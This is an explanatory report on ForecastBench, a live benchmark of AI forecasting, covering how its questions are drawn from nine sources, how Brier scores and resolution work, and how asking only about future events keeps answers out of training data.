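# How ForecastBench generates and resolves its questions, and how it keeps answers out of training data

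## Why forecasting tests leak, and what ForecastBench set out to do

ForecastBench is a public test of how well AI language models predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the test and publishes hundreds of questions about future events every two weeks. Teams submit a probability for each question, and FRI scores the forecasts over the following weeks, months and years as the outcomes become known. Its leaderboard includes both human forecasters and models.

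Seven researchers built ForecastBench: Ezra Karger, Houtan Bastani and Zachary Jacobs of FRI; Chen Yueh-Han of New York University; Danny Halawi and Fred Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley; and Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose work on forecasting tournaments popularised the word "superforecaster" for people with a proven record of accuracy. They released it in September 2024 and described it in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The version that went to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, is Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025).

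Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records a $100,000 grant for FRI to work on such a benchmark with the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist. The grant came from a call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Karger and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that they expected Open Philanthropy's funding to keep the benchmark running until at least mid-2027.

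### How a forecast gets its score

Every ForecastBench question is binary, and the forecaster answers with the probability that an event will happen. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, or (f − o)², so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 0.5 on every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the baseline for a forecaster with no information. The current leaderboard shows a percentage instead. According to the research group Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% is equivalent to an uninformed guess.

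Squaring the difference rewards honest forecasts. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecast of f scores (f − p)² + p(1 − p) on average. The first term is zero when the forecaster reports exactly p. The second is the event's own unpredictability, which no forecaster can reduce. For an event with a true probability of 0.8, an honest forecast of 0.8 averages 0.16, while a forecast of 1 averages 0.20.

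By this measure, superforecasters were clearly ahead in the 2024 round. The median forecast of 39 superforecasters averaged 0.096 on 200 questions, compared with 0.122 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.121 for the median forecast of 500 members of the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* placed several AI systems level with superforecasters. The top system, built by Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from them in accuracy (p = 0.41).

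The "likely" in that title matters because FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's models. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the models were being compared with an outdated human baseline. FRI planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026, but in November Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI now equals top humans. The newest comparison comes from a different live contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

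### Knowledge cutoffs and contamination

These scores are meaningful only if the models were forecasting rather than recalling answers from their training data. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data is supposed to end. Before ForecastBench, researchers relied on this date to build static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions whose answers are already known. They picked questions that resolved after the cutoff so that the model, in principle, would not know the answers.

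Karger and colleagues give the example "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023". The question resolved on 1 January 2024, so it is a fair test of any model whose training cutoff falls before the end of 2023. The test is easier for models with later cutoffs, because a model with a cutoff at the end of November has eleven months without a detonation in its training data and only one month left to forecast. A model trained on text from 2024 can score well because the answer is in its training data, a problem called training-data leakage, or contamination.

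*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early trial of OpenAI's GPT-3 on true-or-false questions from Metaculus. The experimenter had not filtered the questions by date, so some of the answers would have been in GPT-3's training data.

A little leakage can spoil a result. A forecaster who doesn't know the outcome can't get below the p(1 − p) term on average, but a model that has memorised it can forecast 1 or 0 and get a perfect score of zero. If the best model from 2024, which scored 0.122, had memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, all of average difficulty, its score would have dropped to about 0.098. That is almost level with the superforecasters, without any improvement in its forecasting.

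### What goes wrong with a fixed test

Karger and colleagues had three complaints about static benchmarks, the simplest being that they expire. Newer models have later training cutoffs, and eventually those cutoffs fall after the test questions have resolved.

Zou and colleagues built the Autocast dataset from 6,707 questions in three forecasting tournaments, and reserved the questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022 for testing. They added more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model could receive only what a human forecaster could have read at the time. They acknowledged that a model could answer by memorising what had happened, and that one trained on data from after mid-2021 would not truly be forecasting. The models they tested, built on T5 and GPT-2, were old enough to avoid this problem. The best model answered 65% of the true-or-false questions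 correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd.

Less than two years later, Autocast was out of date for current models. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted that training cutoffs had moved past 2022 and gathered a new set, with 914 test questions that all opened on or after 1 June 2023. The strongest model in their study had a stated cutoff of April 2023, only weeks before the first test questions opened. Their system, which searched the news before forecasting, scored 0.179 against the human crowd's 0.149. Within about a year, this set was out of date too. Its questions had resolved by January 2024, and Karger and colleagues pointed out that the latest models had later cutoffs. Three of the paper's four authors (Halawi, Zhang and Chen) went on to build ForecastBench.

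Researchers can always collect a new set of questions, but then they can't compare their results with those on the old set. Halawi and colleagues got 71.5% of their questions right, better than the best published result on Autocast, 67.9%. They argued that their questions were also harder, since the human crowd got only 77.0% of them right. I don't think the crowd figures alone show this. Autocast's crowd figure uses the last forecast before a question closed, when people knew most, while Halawi and colleagues averaged over several dates spread across the time each question was open, so some of the difference may be due to timing.

 

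Any fixed forecasting dataset still loses value as newer models arrive, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) acknowledges when introducing its own question set, which runs to April 2025. The paper therefore first describes a general method for making questions from daily news, which other researchers can rerun later.

Karger and colleagues' second complaint is that estimates of a model's cutoff may be wrong. People usually base them on the time range of the pre-training data, the bulk text a model learns from first. Post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, can then add newer facts.

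Models' training cutoffs are uncertain, as Halawi and colleagues' list shows. They relied on official statements, but found no public date for three of the fifteen models and only "early 2023" for Google's Gemini-Pro. The stated cutoff of Yi-34B-Chat was June 2023, the month their test questions begin. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, which they used in their system, they give September 2021 in one place and January 2021 in another.

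They did check for leakage from post-training by asking the two OpenAI models in their system about 20 major events from June to September 2023, after both cutoffs. Every answer either disclaimed knowledge of the event or was made up. GPT-4-1106-Preview also answered correctly about all 20 events from shortly before its cutoff. This is decent evidence against widespread leakage but weak evidence against a small leak. If post-training had passed on one such event in ten, a sample of 20 would still have included none of them about 12% of the time. The complaint therefore rests on outsiders being unable to inspect the training data and on small leaks being hard to find by asking, not on a documented case of post-training giving away a forecasting answer.

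The third complaint is that developers have a reason to exaggerate their model's accuracy, because they profit from being able to call it the best. They can do so when a test and its answers are public. Karger and colleagues grant that some manipulation is easy to spot, but think that subtler manipulation, or overfitting a model to a known test, is harder to catch. The studies they cite found contamination and memorisation in popular language models generally. For forecasting tests in particular, the argument still rests on developers' motive and opportunity.

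### Asking only about the future

ForecastBench therefore uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. Every night, its software adds new questions from nine sources to a question bank and removes any that have resolved. Every two weeks, ForecastBench draws a new set from the bank, and teams must submit their forecasts while the outcomes are still unknown.

A static benchmark is valid only if the developer's stated training cutoff is true, so readers have to trust the party with the most to gain from a good score. A test on future events requires only that forecasts be submitted before the outcome, so it needs no cutoff. Karger and colleagues conclude that an answer "cannot be leaked in any training data (by construction)", and Epoch AI likewise says ForecastBench has no risk of training contamination.

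One drawback is delay. A static benchmark can return a score the same day, but FRI waits 50 days before adding a new model to the leaderboard, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part in the round of 31 August 2025 and was not due to appear on the leaderboard until 20 October.

Fresh questions also don't solve the old problem of comparison, because models that enter in different rounds answer different questions. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues therefore adjust each Brier score for the question's estimated difficulty. They acknowledge that the ranking of GPT-4.5 against the superforecasters is extrapolated entirely through the models that came in between.

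## How questions are drawn from nine sources

ForecastBench's question bank contains market questions, which come ready-made from four forecasting platforms, and dataset questions, which FRI generates by filling templates with data from five public sources.

### The nightly update

A nightly job starts updating the question bank at 0:00 UTC. In the public code by Karger and colleagues, each source has one program that fetches the latest data and another that updates the questions. The job then records the newest resolution values, which are the market prices, data points and outcomes that FRI uses to score forecasts. Finally, a language model sorts the questions by topic and flags invalid or low-quality ones, which the job drops.

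In 2024 that language model was gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and the method came from an earlier study by Halawi and colleagues. The code for these steps also lists software for models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, so FRI could switch models easily.

The filter removed very few questions. Karger and colleagues counted 405 Manifold questions before filtering and 372 after. Polymarket lost one of 915, and Metaculus lost none of 722. Manifold may have lost the most because it lets any user post a question. Every dataset question passed. FRI writes the templates for those questions itself, so they contain little for a filter to catch.

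### Importing market questions

For each market question, the bank stores the platform's wording, background text, opening and closing dates, resolution criteria and latest crowd forecast. One Metaculus question in the July 2024 round asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake (a convincing AI-made fake) for losing a major election before 2025. The election had to have more than three million votes. The Metaculus community put the probability at 29% when FRI built the question set. FRI uses Metaculus's final answer to resolve such a question instead of judging the outcome itself.

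Karger and colleagues choose market questions with a lot of active trading, because these tend to be better questions. But even actively traded questions can have a nearly certain answer. In an analysis of ForecastBench's resolved market forecasts, Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) found that half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If a price of 0.95 is accurate, a forecaster who repeats it gets an average Brier score of 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05), and no one can do better on average without information that the price doesn't reflect. These questions penalise bad forecasters heavily but do little to distinguish good forecasters from each other.

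### Generating dataset questions

A dataset question is based on numbers or records that a third party keeps up to date. ACLED, for example, is a database of political violence and protest around the world. One ACLED question in the round of 28 September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the 360 days before the round. That average is the 360-day total divided by 12.

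FRI can reuse this template for other countries and other kinds of event, which helps explain why ACLED supplied 3,220 questions. The templates also have blanks for the dates, so a dataset question can be asked again in a later round with new dates. A market question about a single event leaves the question bank permanently once it resolves.

The table gives the number of questions from each source in Karger and colleagues' 2024 count. Most of the examples come from Bastani and colleagues' list of questions from the September 2025 round.

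| Source | What it supplies | Questions in 2024 | Example question or main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Crowd forecasts on policy and security | 18 | Will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September 2025? |
| Manifold | Prices from a play-money market | 405 | Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030? |
| Metaculus | Crowd forecasts | 722 | Will the US health agency CDC report at least 10,000 US cases of H5 bird flu before 2026? |
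| Polymarket | Prices from a real-money market | 915 | About half of the questions concern sports |
| ACLED | Records of conflict and protest | 3,220 | Will the Philippines have more riots than usual? |
| DBnomics | Statistics from public institutions worldwide | 52 | Will Abbeville, in France, be warmer on a later date than on 21 July 2024? |
| FRED | US economic data | 166 | Will 30-year expected inflation be higher on 28 September 2026 than a year earlier? |
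| Wikipedia | Records, rankings and other tables | 428 | Will Summer McIntosh still hold the 400 m individual medley world record on 28 October 2025? |
| Yahoo! Finance | Market data | 509 | Share prices |

The bank therefore held 2,060 market questions and 4,375 dataset questions, and ACLED supplied half of the total. The counts will have changed since, but Dominus listed the same nine sources in August 2026.

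### One question, field by field

ForecastBench publishes each question as a structured record with the same fields for every source. Karger and colleagues show the full record for a DBnomics question about the temperature in Abbeville, France.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | meteofrance_TEMPERATURE_celsius.07005.D |
| Source | DBnomics |
| Introduction to the source | A short description of DBnomics for the forecaster |
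| Question | The probability that the daily average temperature at the Abbeville weather station will be higher on the resolution date than on the forecast due date |
| Background | A link to the station's temperature history |
| Market opening date, closing date and criteria | Not applicable |
| Component questions | Not applicable |
| Web address | The station's page on DBnomics |
| Resolution criteria | The value on that page, once the data are out |
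| Freeze date | 12 July 2024, 0:00 UTC |
| Freeze value | 17.95 |
| Meaning of the freeze value | The daily average temperature at Abbeville |
| Resolution dates | 28 July, 20 August and 19 October 2024; 17 January and 21 July 2025; 21 July 2027; 20 July 2029; 19 July 2034 |

The forecast due date was 21 July 2024, and the forecaster gives a separate probability for each of the eight resolution dates, which fall 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days later. FRI counts every year as 365 days, so because of leap years the last two dates fall on 20 and 19 July rather than 21 July.

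The question compares the temperature on each later date with the temperature on 21 July, not with the freeze value of 17.95°C. Because 21 July was nine days after the freeze date, nobody knew the threshold when FRI built the question set. Forecasters answering on 21 July could estimate it better from that day's weather.

All eight forecasts share this threshold, so they aren't independent tests. An unusually hot 21 July 2024 would make "no" more likely on every date. More distant dates aren't always harder to forecast. The easiest is probably 17 January 2025, because a January day in northern France is almost certain to be colder than a July one. For the July dates, the answer depends mostly on whether 21 July 2024 was warm or cool for the season, and this holds about equally for forecasts one year and ten years ahead.

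### Drawing a balanced set

Karger and colleagues take an equal number of questions from each source and then, within each source, aim for an equal number from each topic. They do this to prevent developers from tuning a model to a single type of question. If they drew at random from the whole bank, about half of the questions would come from ACLED.

The original question set had 1,000 questions, of which 500 were standard questions, each about a single event. In their conference slides, Karger and colleagues divide the standard questions into 250 market and 250 dataset questions. If the dataset questions were split equally among the five dataset sources, each source would supply 50. ACLED would then supply a tenth of the standard questions, although it accounts for half of the question bank.

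An equal split makes questions from small sources repeat often. DBnomics had 52 questions in the bank for 50 places, so nearly all of them would appear in every round, while any given ACLED question would have less than a 2% chance of appearing. An exactly equal split also wasn't always possible. Each platform's share of the market questions would be about 62, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative had only 18 in the 2024 count, so the other platforms would have had to make up the difference.

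Balancing by topic greatly changes the mix of market questions. About half of Polymarket's questions were on sports, so a random draw of 62 would include about 32 sports questions. Spreading the draw evenly across the nine topics reduces that to about eight, even after allowing for topics that have only two or three questions.

It has almost no effect on the dataset questions, because four of the five sources each cover a single topic. ACLED's questions were all on security, DBnomics' were all on the environment, and FRED's and Yahoo! Finance's were all on economics. Only Wikipedia's questions covered several topics, mainly health and sports. No dataset question in the 2024 bank was on politics. Karger and colleagues said they were adding more dataset questions to even out the topics.

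### Combination questions and the smaller set

The other 500 questions in the original set were combination questions. Each paired two standard questions from the same source and asked for the probability of each of four outcomes: both events happen, only the first happens, only the second happens, or neither does. The 2024 question bank could supply about 6.2 million such pairs.

Combination questions test whether a forecaster understands how events are related. Karger and colleagues give the example of the S&P 500, the main US share index, reaching a record high, which is largely unrelated to whether Spain wins the World Cup but closely related to whether the US enters a recession.

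Another example pairs two French weather stations. If each station has a 50% chance of being warmer on the later date and the two are independent, each of the four outcomes has a probability of 25%. But the same weather often covers both places, so the true probabilities might be 40% for both being warmer, 40% for neither, and 10% for each of the two outcomes with only one station being warmer. A forecaster could then give the right probability for each station and still get all four combined probabilities wrong.

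These questions also made entries very long. A standard market question needed one forecast, and a market combination needed four. A standard dataset question needed eight, one per resolution date, and a dataset combination needed 32. With 250 questions of each type, a full entry contained 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32) = 11,250 forecasts, 8,000 of them for dataset combinations. Karger and colleagues wanted a set too large for people to complete by hand in the day allowed, but capped it at 1,000 questions so that smaller teams could afford to take part.

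The human forecasters answered only standard questions. To compare them with models on combinations, Karger and colleagues multiplied the forecasters' probabilities for the separate events, as if the events were independent. This probably understates how well people would have done, but adding the combinations widened the superforecasters' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.096 to 0.076, while the model's rose from 0.122 to 0.131.

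Exactly one of a combination's four outcomes happens, so a forecaster who gives each a probability of 25% always averages 0.1875, below the 0.25 baseline for standard questions. The superforecasters' lower score on combinations therefore doesn't mean that they were better at them than at single events. Combinations should have lowered Claude's score too, so its rise is more striking.

By October 2025, FRI had dropped combination questions. Bastani and colleagues' relaunch announcement describes rounds of 250 market and 250 dataset questions, as in the standard half of the original set, but doesn't explain the change. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, also told outside teams to expect 500 questions. Dominus found this format still in use in August 2026, with one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question.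 A full entry now has at most 2,250 forecasts, a fifth of the original number.

The smaller set is easier to answer, but it no longer directly tests how well a forecaster understands the links between events. The combined probabilities also implied conditional forecasts, since the probability of B if A happens is P(A and B) divided by P(A). In November 2026, after talking to FRI staff, Alexander put conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, first on a list of remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

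### Narrow questions with clear answers

Templates make questions easy to produce, but many of them are about things few people need forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that no one would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because weather models already do this. An equally narrow Wikipedia question from 2024 asked whether the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, would rise by at least 1%. Her rating was 2489, so she needed to gain about 25 points.

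Good Judgment argues that AI has a built-in advantage on dataset questions, which have plenty of past data and clear base rates. It says some market questions are similar, such as those on casualties in an ongoing conflict or the price of a commodity on a given day. The India–Pakistan question in the table above is close to this type.

Good Judgment considers less routine questions more useful, and it has a commercial interest in them. But the Forecasting Research Institute largely agrees about the difference between the two types. It says market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting skill, because they often require judgement about new, one-off events.

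In July 2026 ForecastBench announced updated dataset questions for the autumn, along with quantile questions. Forecasters answer quantile questions with a number instead of the probability of a yes, such as the weekly change in Apple's share price that has a 95% chance of not being exceeded. This would address another of Good Judgment's complaints, that ForecastBench has only yes/no questions.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch in which AI agents research the web and write questions about real events instead of using templates. The system produced 14,073 detailed questions, of which 1,793 passed its checks for problems such as ambiguity, and 1,499 remained after it removed duplicates. Agents resolved these questions several months later. The paper estimates that about 96% of the questions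 were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly.

Even a 5% error rate can have a large effect on Brier scores. A forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0025 when the event happens and FutureSearch's agents record it correctly, but 0.9025 when they record the wrong answer. If they make this mistake one time in 20, the average score rises to 0.0475. Such errors affect every forecaster, so they distort rankings less than scores, but they make small differences harder to detect. In the paper's experiment, breaking questions into smaller parts improved the Brier score only from 0.141 to 0.132.

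ForecastBench avoids most of this problem on dataset questions. To resolve the Abbeville question, a program only has to compare two temperatures, which takes almost no effort and leaves little room for dispute. In exchange, FRI accepts narrower questions and uses market questions to cover events that don't fit a template.

To give those events enough weight, FRI averages the market and dataset scores separately and gives each half the weight in the total. In the 2024 comparison with human forecasters, the dataset half contained 422 forecasts and the market half only 76, so each market forecast counted about five and a half times as much as a dataset forecast. This keeps the templates from dominating the result, but half of the score then depends on far fewer answers.

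## Forecasting rounds, resolution and the public release of code and data

ForecastBench updates its question bank and scores every night and publishes a new question set every other Sunday. It surveys human forecasters only occasionally.

### One round, date by date

Bastani and colleagues gave 9 November 2025 as the next forecast due date in their guide for outside teams. Their timetable for that round works out as follows.

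| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025, 0:00 UTC | FRI draws the question set and records the freeze values |
| 9 November, 0:00 UTC | FRI publishes the question set on GitHub |
| 9 November, 23:59:59 UTC | Deadline for forecasts |
| 10 November | FRI publishes the forecasts |
| 16 November | First resolution date for dataset questions (7 days) |
| 23 November | FRI begins resolving forecasts; the next round takes place |
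| 9 December | Second resolution date for dataset questions (30 days) |
| 29 December | New entrants join the main leaderboard |

To take part, a team emails FRI, which sets up a private cloud folder for the team's forecasts. The team can practice on an old question set. On the due date, it downloads the new set, runs its system and uploads a file of probabilities.

FRI draws the questions ten days early to leave time for a human survey. In 2024, each member of the public spent about an hour on 20 of the 200 questions in the human set, which produced an average of 49 answers per question. The superforecasters had nine days. They also started with 20 questions each and worked alone, but about halfway through, Karger and colleagues let them see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. The superforecaster median is based on an average of eight answers per question, and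 on only three for some questions.

This schedule gave people and models the same questions and freeze values but not always the same news, although Karger and colleagues say that both had the same information. Someone who answered the survey on 13 July 2024 couldn't have read the following week's news, while a model with a news search could use articles published up to 21 July. This difference probably mattered little in 2024, when giving models recent news didn't improve their scores. It could matter more in a new survey, because today's leading entries search for current information.

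AI teams get only 24 hours, which limits the time they have to game the test or answer by hand. With the original 1,000 questions, one person working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each. With the current 500, ten people working for eight hours could spend almost ten minutes on each. A determined team could therefore answer by hand, though it would be expensive.

### Resolving market questions

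A market question resolves to whatever outcome the platform records, and resolution can take years. One Metaculus question in the 2024 bank is whether the Cavendish, the standard supermarket banana, will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. It closes on 31 December 2034.

To avoid waiting that long, Karger and colleagues gave forecasts on unresolved questions an interim score, the squared difference between the forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. If a model's forecast for the Cavendish's decline is 0.30 and the previous day's crowd forecast was 0.45, the interim score is (0.30 − 0.45)², or 0.0225. When the question resolves, the final score replaces the interim one and is 0.49 if the answer is yes or 0.09 if it is no.

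Karger and colleagues call the interim score a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. But it is too low on average. If the crowd's 0.45 is accurate, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected final score of 0.45 × 0.49 + 0.55 × 0.09 = 0.27, twelve times its interim score of 0.0225. The interim score leaves out the event's own unpredictability, which is c(1 − c) for a crowd forecast of c. This omission lowers the scores of all forecasters on the same question equally, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them. A more serious problem is that a forecaster who rightly disagrees with the crowd gets a worse score until the crowd changes its mind or the question resolves.

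FRI seems to have stopped using interim scores for unresolved questions. Karger and colleagues still described them in their April 2025 conference slides, and the superforecasters' market score in the paper covered 76 questions, both resolved and unresolved. In August 2026, Dominus recalculated that score from only the 57 resolved questions. The current leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Dominus got 75.58%, and the published figure was 75.6%. Such a close match would be unlikely if unresolved questions still counted.

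Counting only resolved questions can distort early scores, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until the deadline passes. For example, if 100 questions have a one-year deadline and each is about an event with a 10% chance of happening, about five will have resolved after six months, all of them yes. A forecaster who correctly answered 0.10 to every question would then have an average score of 0.81, which would fall to 0.09 by the end of the year. FRI's difficulty adjustment should remove much of this distortion, since an accurate market price would have scored just as badly on the early questions.

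### Resolving dataset questions

For a dataset question, FRI resolves the forecast for each resolution date separately, once the source has published the data. It uses the latest available figures and keeps checking them, so a later revision can change an old score.

Later revisions to ACLED's data can change a question's answer, as the question about riots in the Philippines shows. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 probability that the country will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. ACLED has recorded 144 riots over those 360 days, an average of 12, and then records 13 in the 30 days before 27 December. The answer is yes and the model scores 0.09. A few months later, ACLED adds 24 riots that it had missed in the earlier period. The average rises to 14 while the later count stays at 13, so the answer becomes no and the score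 becomes 0.49.

Revisions like this change the answer only when the two numbers are close. One reversal among 250 forecasts would move this model's average by 0.0016. Using the latest data gives the most accurate answer, but it also means a ForecastBench score is never completely final, so anyone who quotes one should give the date.

### Missing forecasts

Karger and colleagues required every model to answer every question and filled in any missing forecasts. They used 0.5 for dataset questions and the crowd forecast on the due date for market questions. They admitted that some might find the market rule too generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage just by copying prices from the platforms' websites.

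With these default answers, a team could have scored well by submitting nothing. The 2024 leaderboard included an "Imputed Forecaster" made up entirely of them. It scored 0.149 on the full set of 1,000 questions and came 17th, and its market score of 0.048 was better than that of any model in the top 50.

Leaving a market question blank scored better, on average, than copying the price FRI supplied (the freeze value), because the due-date price was ten days newer. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found an average Brier score of 0.0767 for the due-date price and 0.0843 for the freeze value. Karger and colleagues report that the top models gave valid forecasts on every question, so the rule didn't affect the top of the leaderboard.

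The current rule appears to be stricter. According to Dominus, a model must now answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and FRI fills in missing forecasts with 0.5. This penalizes models for skipping market questions. For example, if the market price is 0.95 and the answer is yes, a skipped question scores 0.25, while a forecast equal to the price would score 0.0025.

But Dominus also found that the Imputed Forecaster still uses the due-date price on every resolved market question. FRI may have kept it as a reference after changing the rule for real entrants, or the old rule may still apply to market questions. The 95% requirement limits the effect. For a model that skipped 5% of its market questions, the choice of rule would change its average market score by only about 0.009.

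### When results appear

FRI publishes each team's forecasts a day after the deadline, before most of the outcomes are known, so nobody can quietly change a forecast later.

Dataset questions have their first resolution date after seven days, the shortest forecasting period, but Bastani and colleagues told teams that resolution begins after 14 days. Some delay in the first scores is unavoidable because the source has to publish the figure for day seven before FRI's nightly job can collect it.

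In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) said that a new entry joins a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. This is shorter than the guide's 14 days, either because FRI had become faster since the guide came out or because 14 days was a cautious estimate.

The threshold of 225 is 90% of the 250 dataset questions in a round. After ten days, only the seven-day forecasts can have resolved, so a new entry's first ranking excludes market questions and measures how well the entry predicts template questions one week ahead.

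A new entry joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. Bastani and colleagues say FRI needs about 50 days of data to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. By then the 30-day forecasts have also come due and some market questions may have resolved, but the dataset half of the score still covers only two of the eight forecasting periods.

FRI waits because rankings on the preliminary leaderboard can change. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median there in March 2026, but only one still was in April, after more questions had resolved. It called the earlier result noise in a small sample. FRI, however, says its analysis shows that the early rankings are robust.

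Both can be right, because models close to the superforecasters' score can cross it without moving far in the ranking. But a result like "above superforecasters" makes headlines, and it can depend on very small differences. Waiting 50 days doesn't remove the problem. According to Dominus's summary of FRI's analysis, only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions stay there after 50 days.

FRI also doesn't let models answer questions from past rounds. A model released on 10 November 2025 would have missed that month's first round by a day. It could have entered the 23 November round and joined the main leaderboard on 12 January 2026, nine weeks after its release.

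### What FRI publishes

ForecastBench's code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The data are on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0. Karger and colleagues say they place no restrictions on who may use the data or for what purpose, but the licence requires users to credit the source and to use the same licence for any adapted version they share.

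The GitHub copy of the data is safer for current work. Karger and colleagues write in the code's public description that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) updates that copy every night. FRI's Hugging Face page has at times shown a copy three weeks old.

FRI releases the question sets, their resolutions, and the forecasts from AI systems, superforecasters and the public. The resolution files mark whether each question has resolved, so users can tell final outcomes from provisional values. Forecasts often include a written rationale, and the superforecasters' files also list their search terms and the web pages they found useful.

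Before releasing the human forecasts, staff read the text and remove anything that could identify the writer. Each participant gets a random identifier. The consent form warned participants that others might use their answers to train AI systems. FRI doesn't check the rationales that AI teams submit.

The terms of Manifold and Metaculus prohibit redistribution, so FRI got explicit permission from both to publish their questions. ACLED's terms already allowed redistribution, but the researchers still met with a representative, who approved the plan. For the other six sources, FRI relies on their public terms or licences.

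FRI's software uses complete files of past values from each source, but FRI can't publish all of these files because some providers allow it to share only modified versions of their data. Outsiders can rebuild the files with the public code, but they need their own access keys for the sources. Because sources revise their data, a rebuilt file may also differ from the one FRI used. The GitHub record helps because it keeps earlier versions of the resolutions and leaderboards.

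### What outsiders can check

The published files are enough to check most of the scoring. Dominus used 2,065 of them, with 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, and reproduced the superforecasters' published market score. Dominus also found that on 4 March 2026 the leaderboard file switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the Brier Index, where higher is better, without changing its column names. Only 106 of the 273 leaderboard rows could be matched by name to entries in the forecast files.

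The files also covered only 33 rounds. Holding a round every two weeks from 21 July 2024 would have produced 54 by early August 2026, so FRI either skipped some rounds or didn't include them in these files.

Outsiders can also see how FRI ran its own models in 2024, because Karger and colleagues published the prompts, settings and code. For most outside entries, they can check how accurate the forecasts were but not how the team produced them or whether a person helped, because teams don't have to release their code or prompts. Some teams appear only under names such as "red-lizard".

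### If the funding ends

If no new funding follows Open Philanthropy's grant, Karger and colleagues promise to keep the existing datasets on GitHub, but they don't promise to run new rounds or continue resolving old ones.

This matters most for long-range forecasts. The first three-year forecasts, from the round of 21 July 2024, come due on 21 July 2027, around the time the grant runs out. The five-year and ten-year forecasts from that round come due in 2029 and 2034. Forecasts over these three periods make up three of every eight dataset forecasts that teams submit. If FRI stopped resolving them, someone else could do so with the public code and new data, provided that the sources still published the same series.

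## What questions about the future rule out, and what they do not

ForecastBench guards against leakage through timing. Teams file their forecasts before the outcomes are known and can't change them afterwards. FRI also doesn't "backfill" forecasts, Bastani and colleagues' term for asking new models questions that have already resolved.

If all of this holds, no model can have memorised an outcome, whatever its training cutoff. Even a model trained on the entire internet up to the morning of the due date would still have to forecast. Karger and colleagues are therefore right that the answers can't leak into training data. But they go too far in saying that this "eliminates concerns of contamination", because training data and web searches can still contain information nearly as useful as the answer, such as other people's forecasts or the usual answers to questions from the same template.

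### Old rounds as backtests

Asking about the future keeps answers out of training data only in a live round. Once a question set has resolved, it is a static benchmark, and its answers are on GitHub. Running a new model on it is a backtest, in which the model has to forecast past events as if from an earlier date.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports such a backtest of a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent runs more searches to settle their disagreements. On 498 forecasts from the July 2024 round, the system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters. On a second set of 602 forecasts, the system scored 0.1099 and the superforecasters 0.1152.

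*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes this as a test on two resolved rounds. The two sets are almost certainly snapshots of the same round, because the superforecasters took part only in July 2024. The larger set also has 104 more forecasts, about as many as one more resolution date would add, and the one-year forecasts had come due in July 2025.

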